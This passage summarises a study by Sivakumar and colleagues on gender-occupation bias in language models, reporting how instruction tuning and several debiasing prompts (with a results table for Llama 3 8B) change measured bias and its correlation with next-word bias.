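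Sivakumar and colleagues also compared two models before and after instruction tuning. Mistral's average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 and Falcon's from 30.9 to 29.5, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning does not substantially change a model's intrinsic biases. This result concerns token probabilities and does not show what happened to the representations.

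They also tested debiasing prompts. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with next-word bias |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| A statement that all workers in each job have the less expected gender | 18.1 | −0.62 |
| The same statement with "most" in place of "all" | 9.3 | −0.47 |

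The placeholders reduced bias the most, although the correlation stayed fairly high. The debiasing statements reversed the correlation, leaving some bias toward linking jobs to the less expected gender. Irrelevant statements, such as one that all people are alive, left the bias at about 29, which suggests that the content of the debiasing statements caused the change. The effects varied by model. With the placeholders, the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three models.

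These prompts lowered the average bias from 27.8 to 5.7 without changing the model's weights, so whatever the weights encode about women, men and jobs stayed the same. The representations that the model computed from the prompts may have changed, but Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure them.
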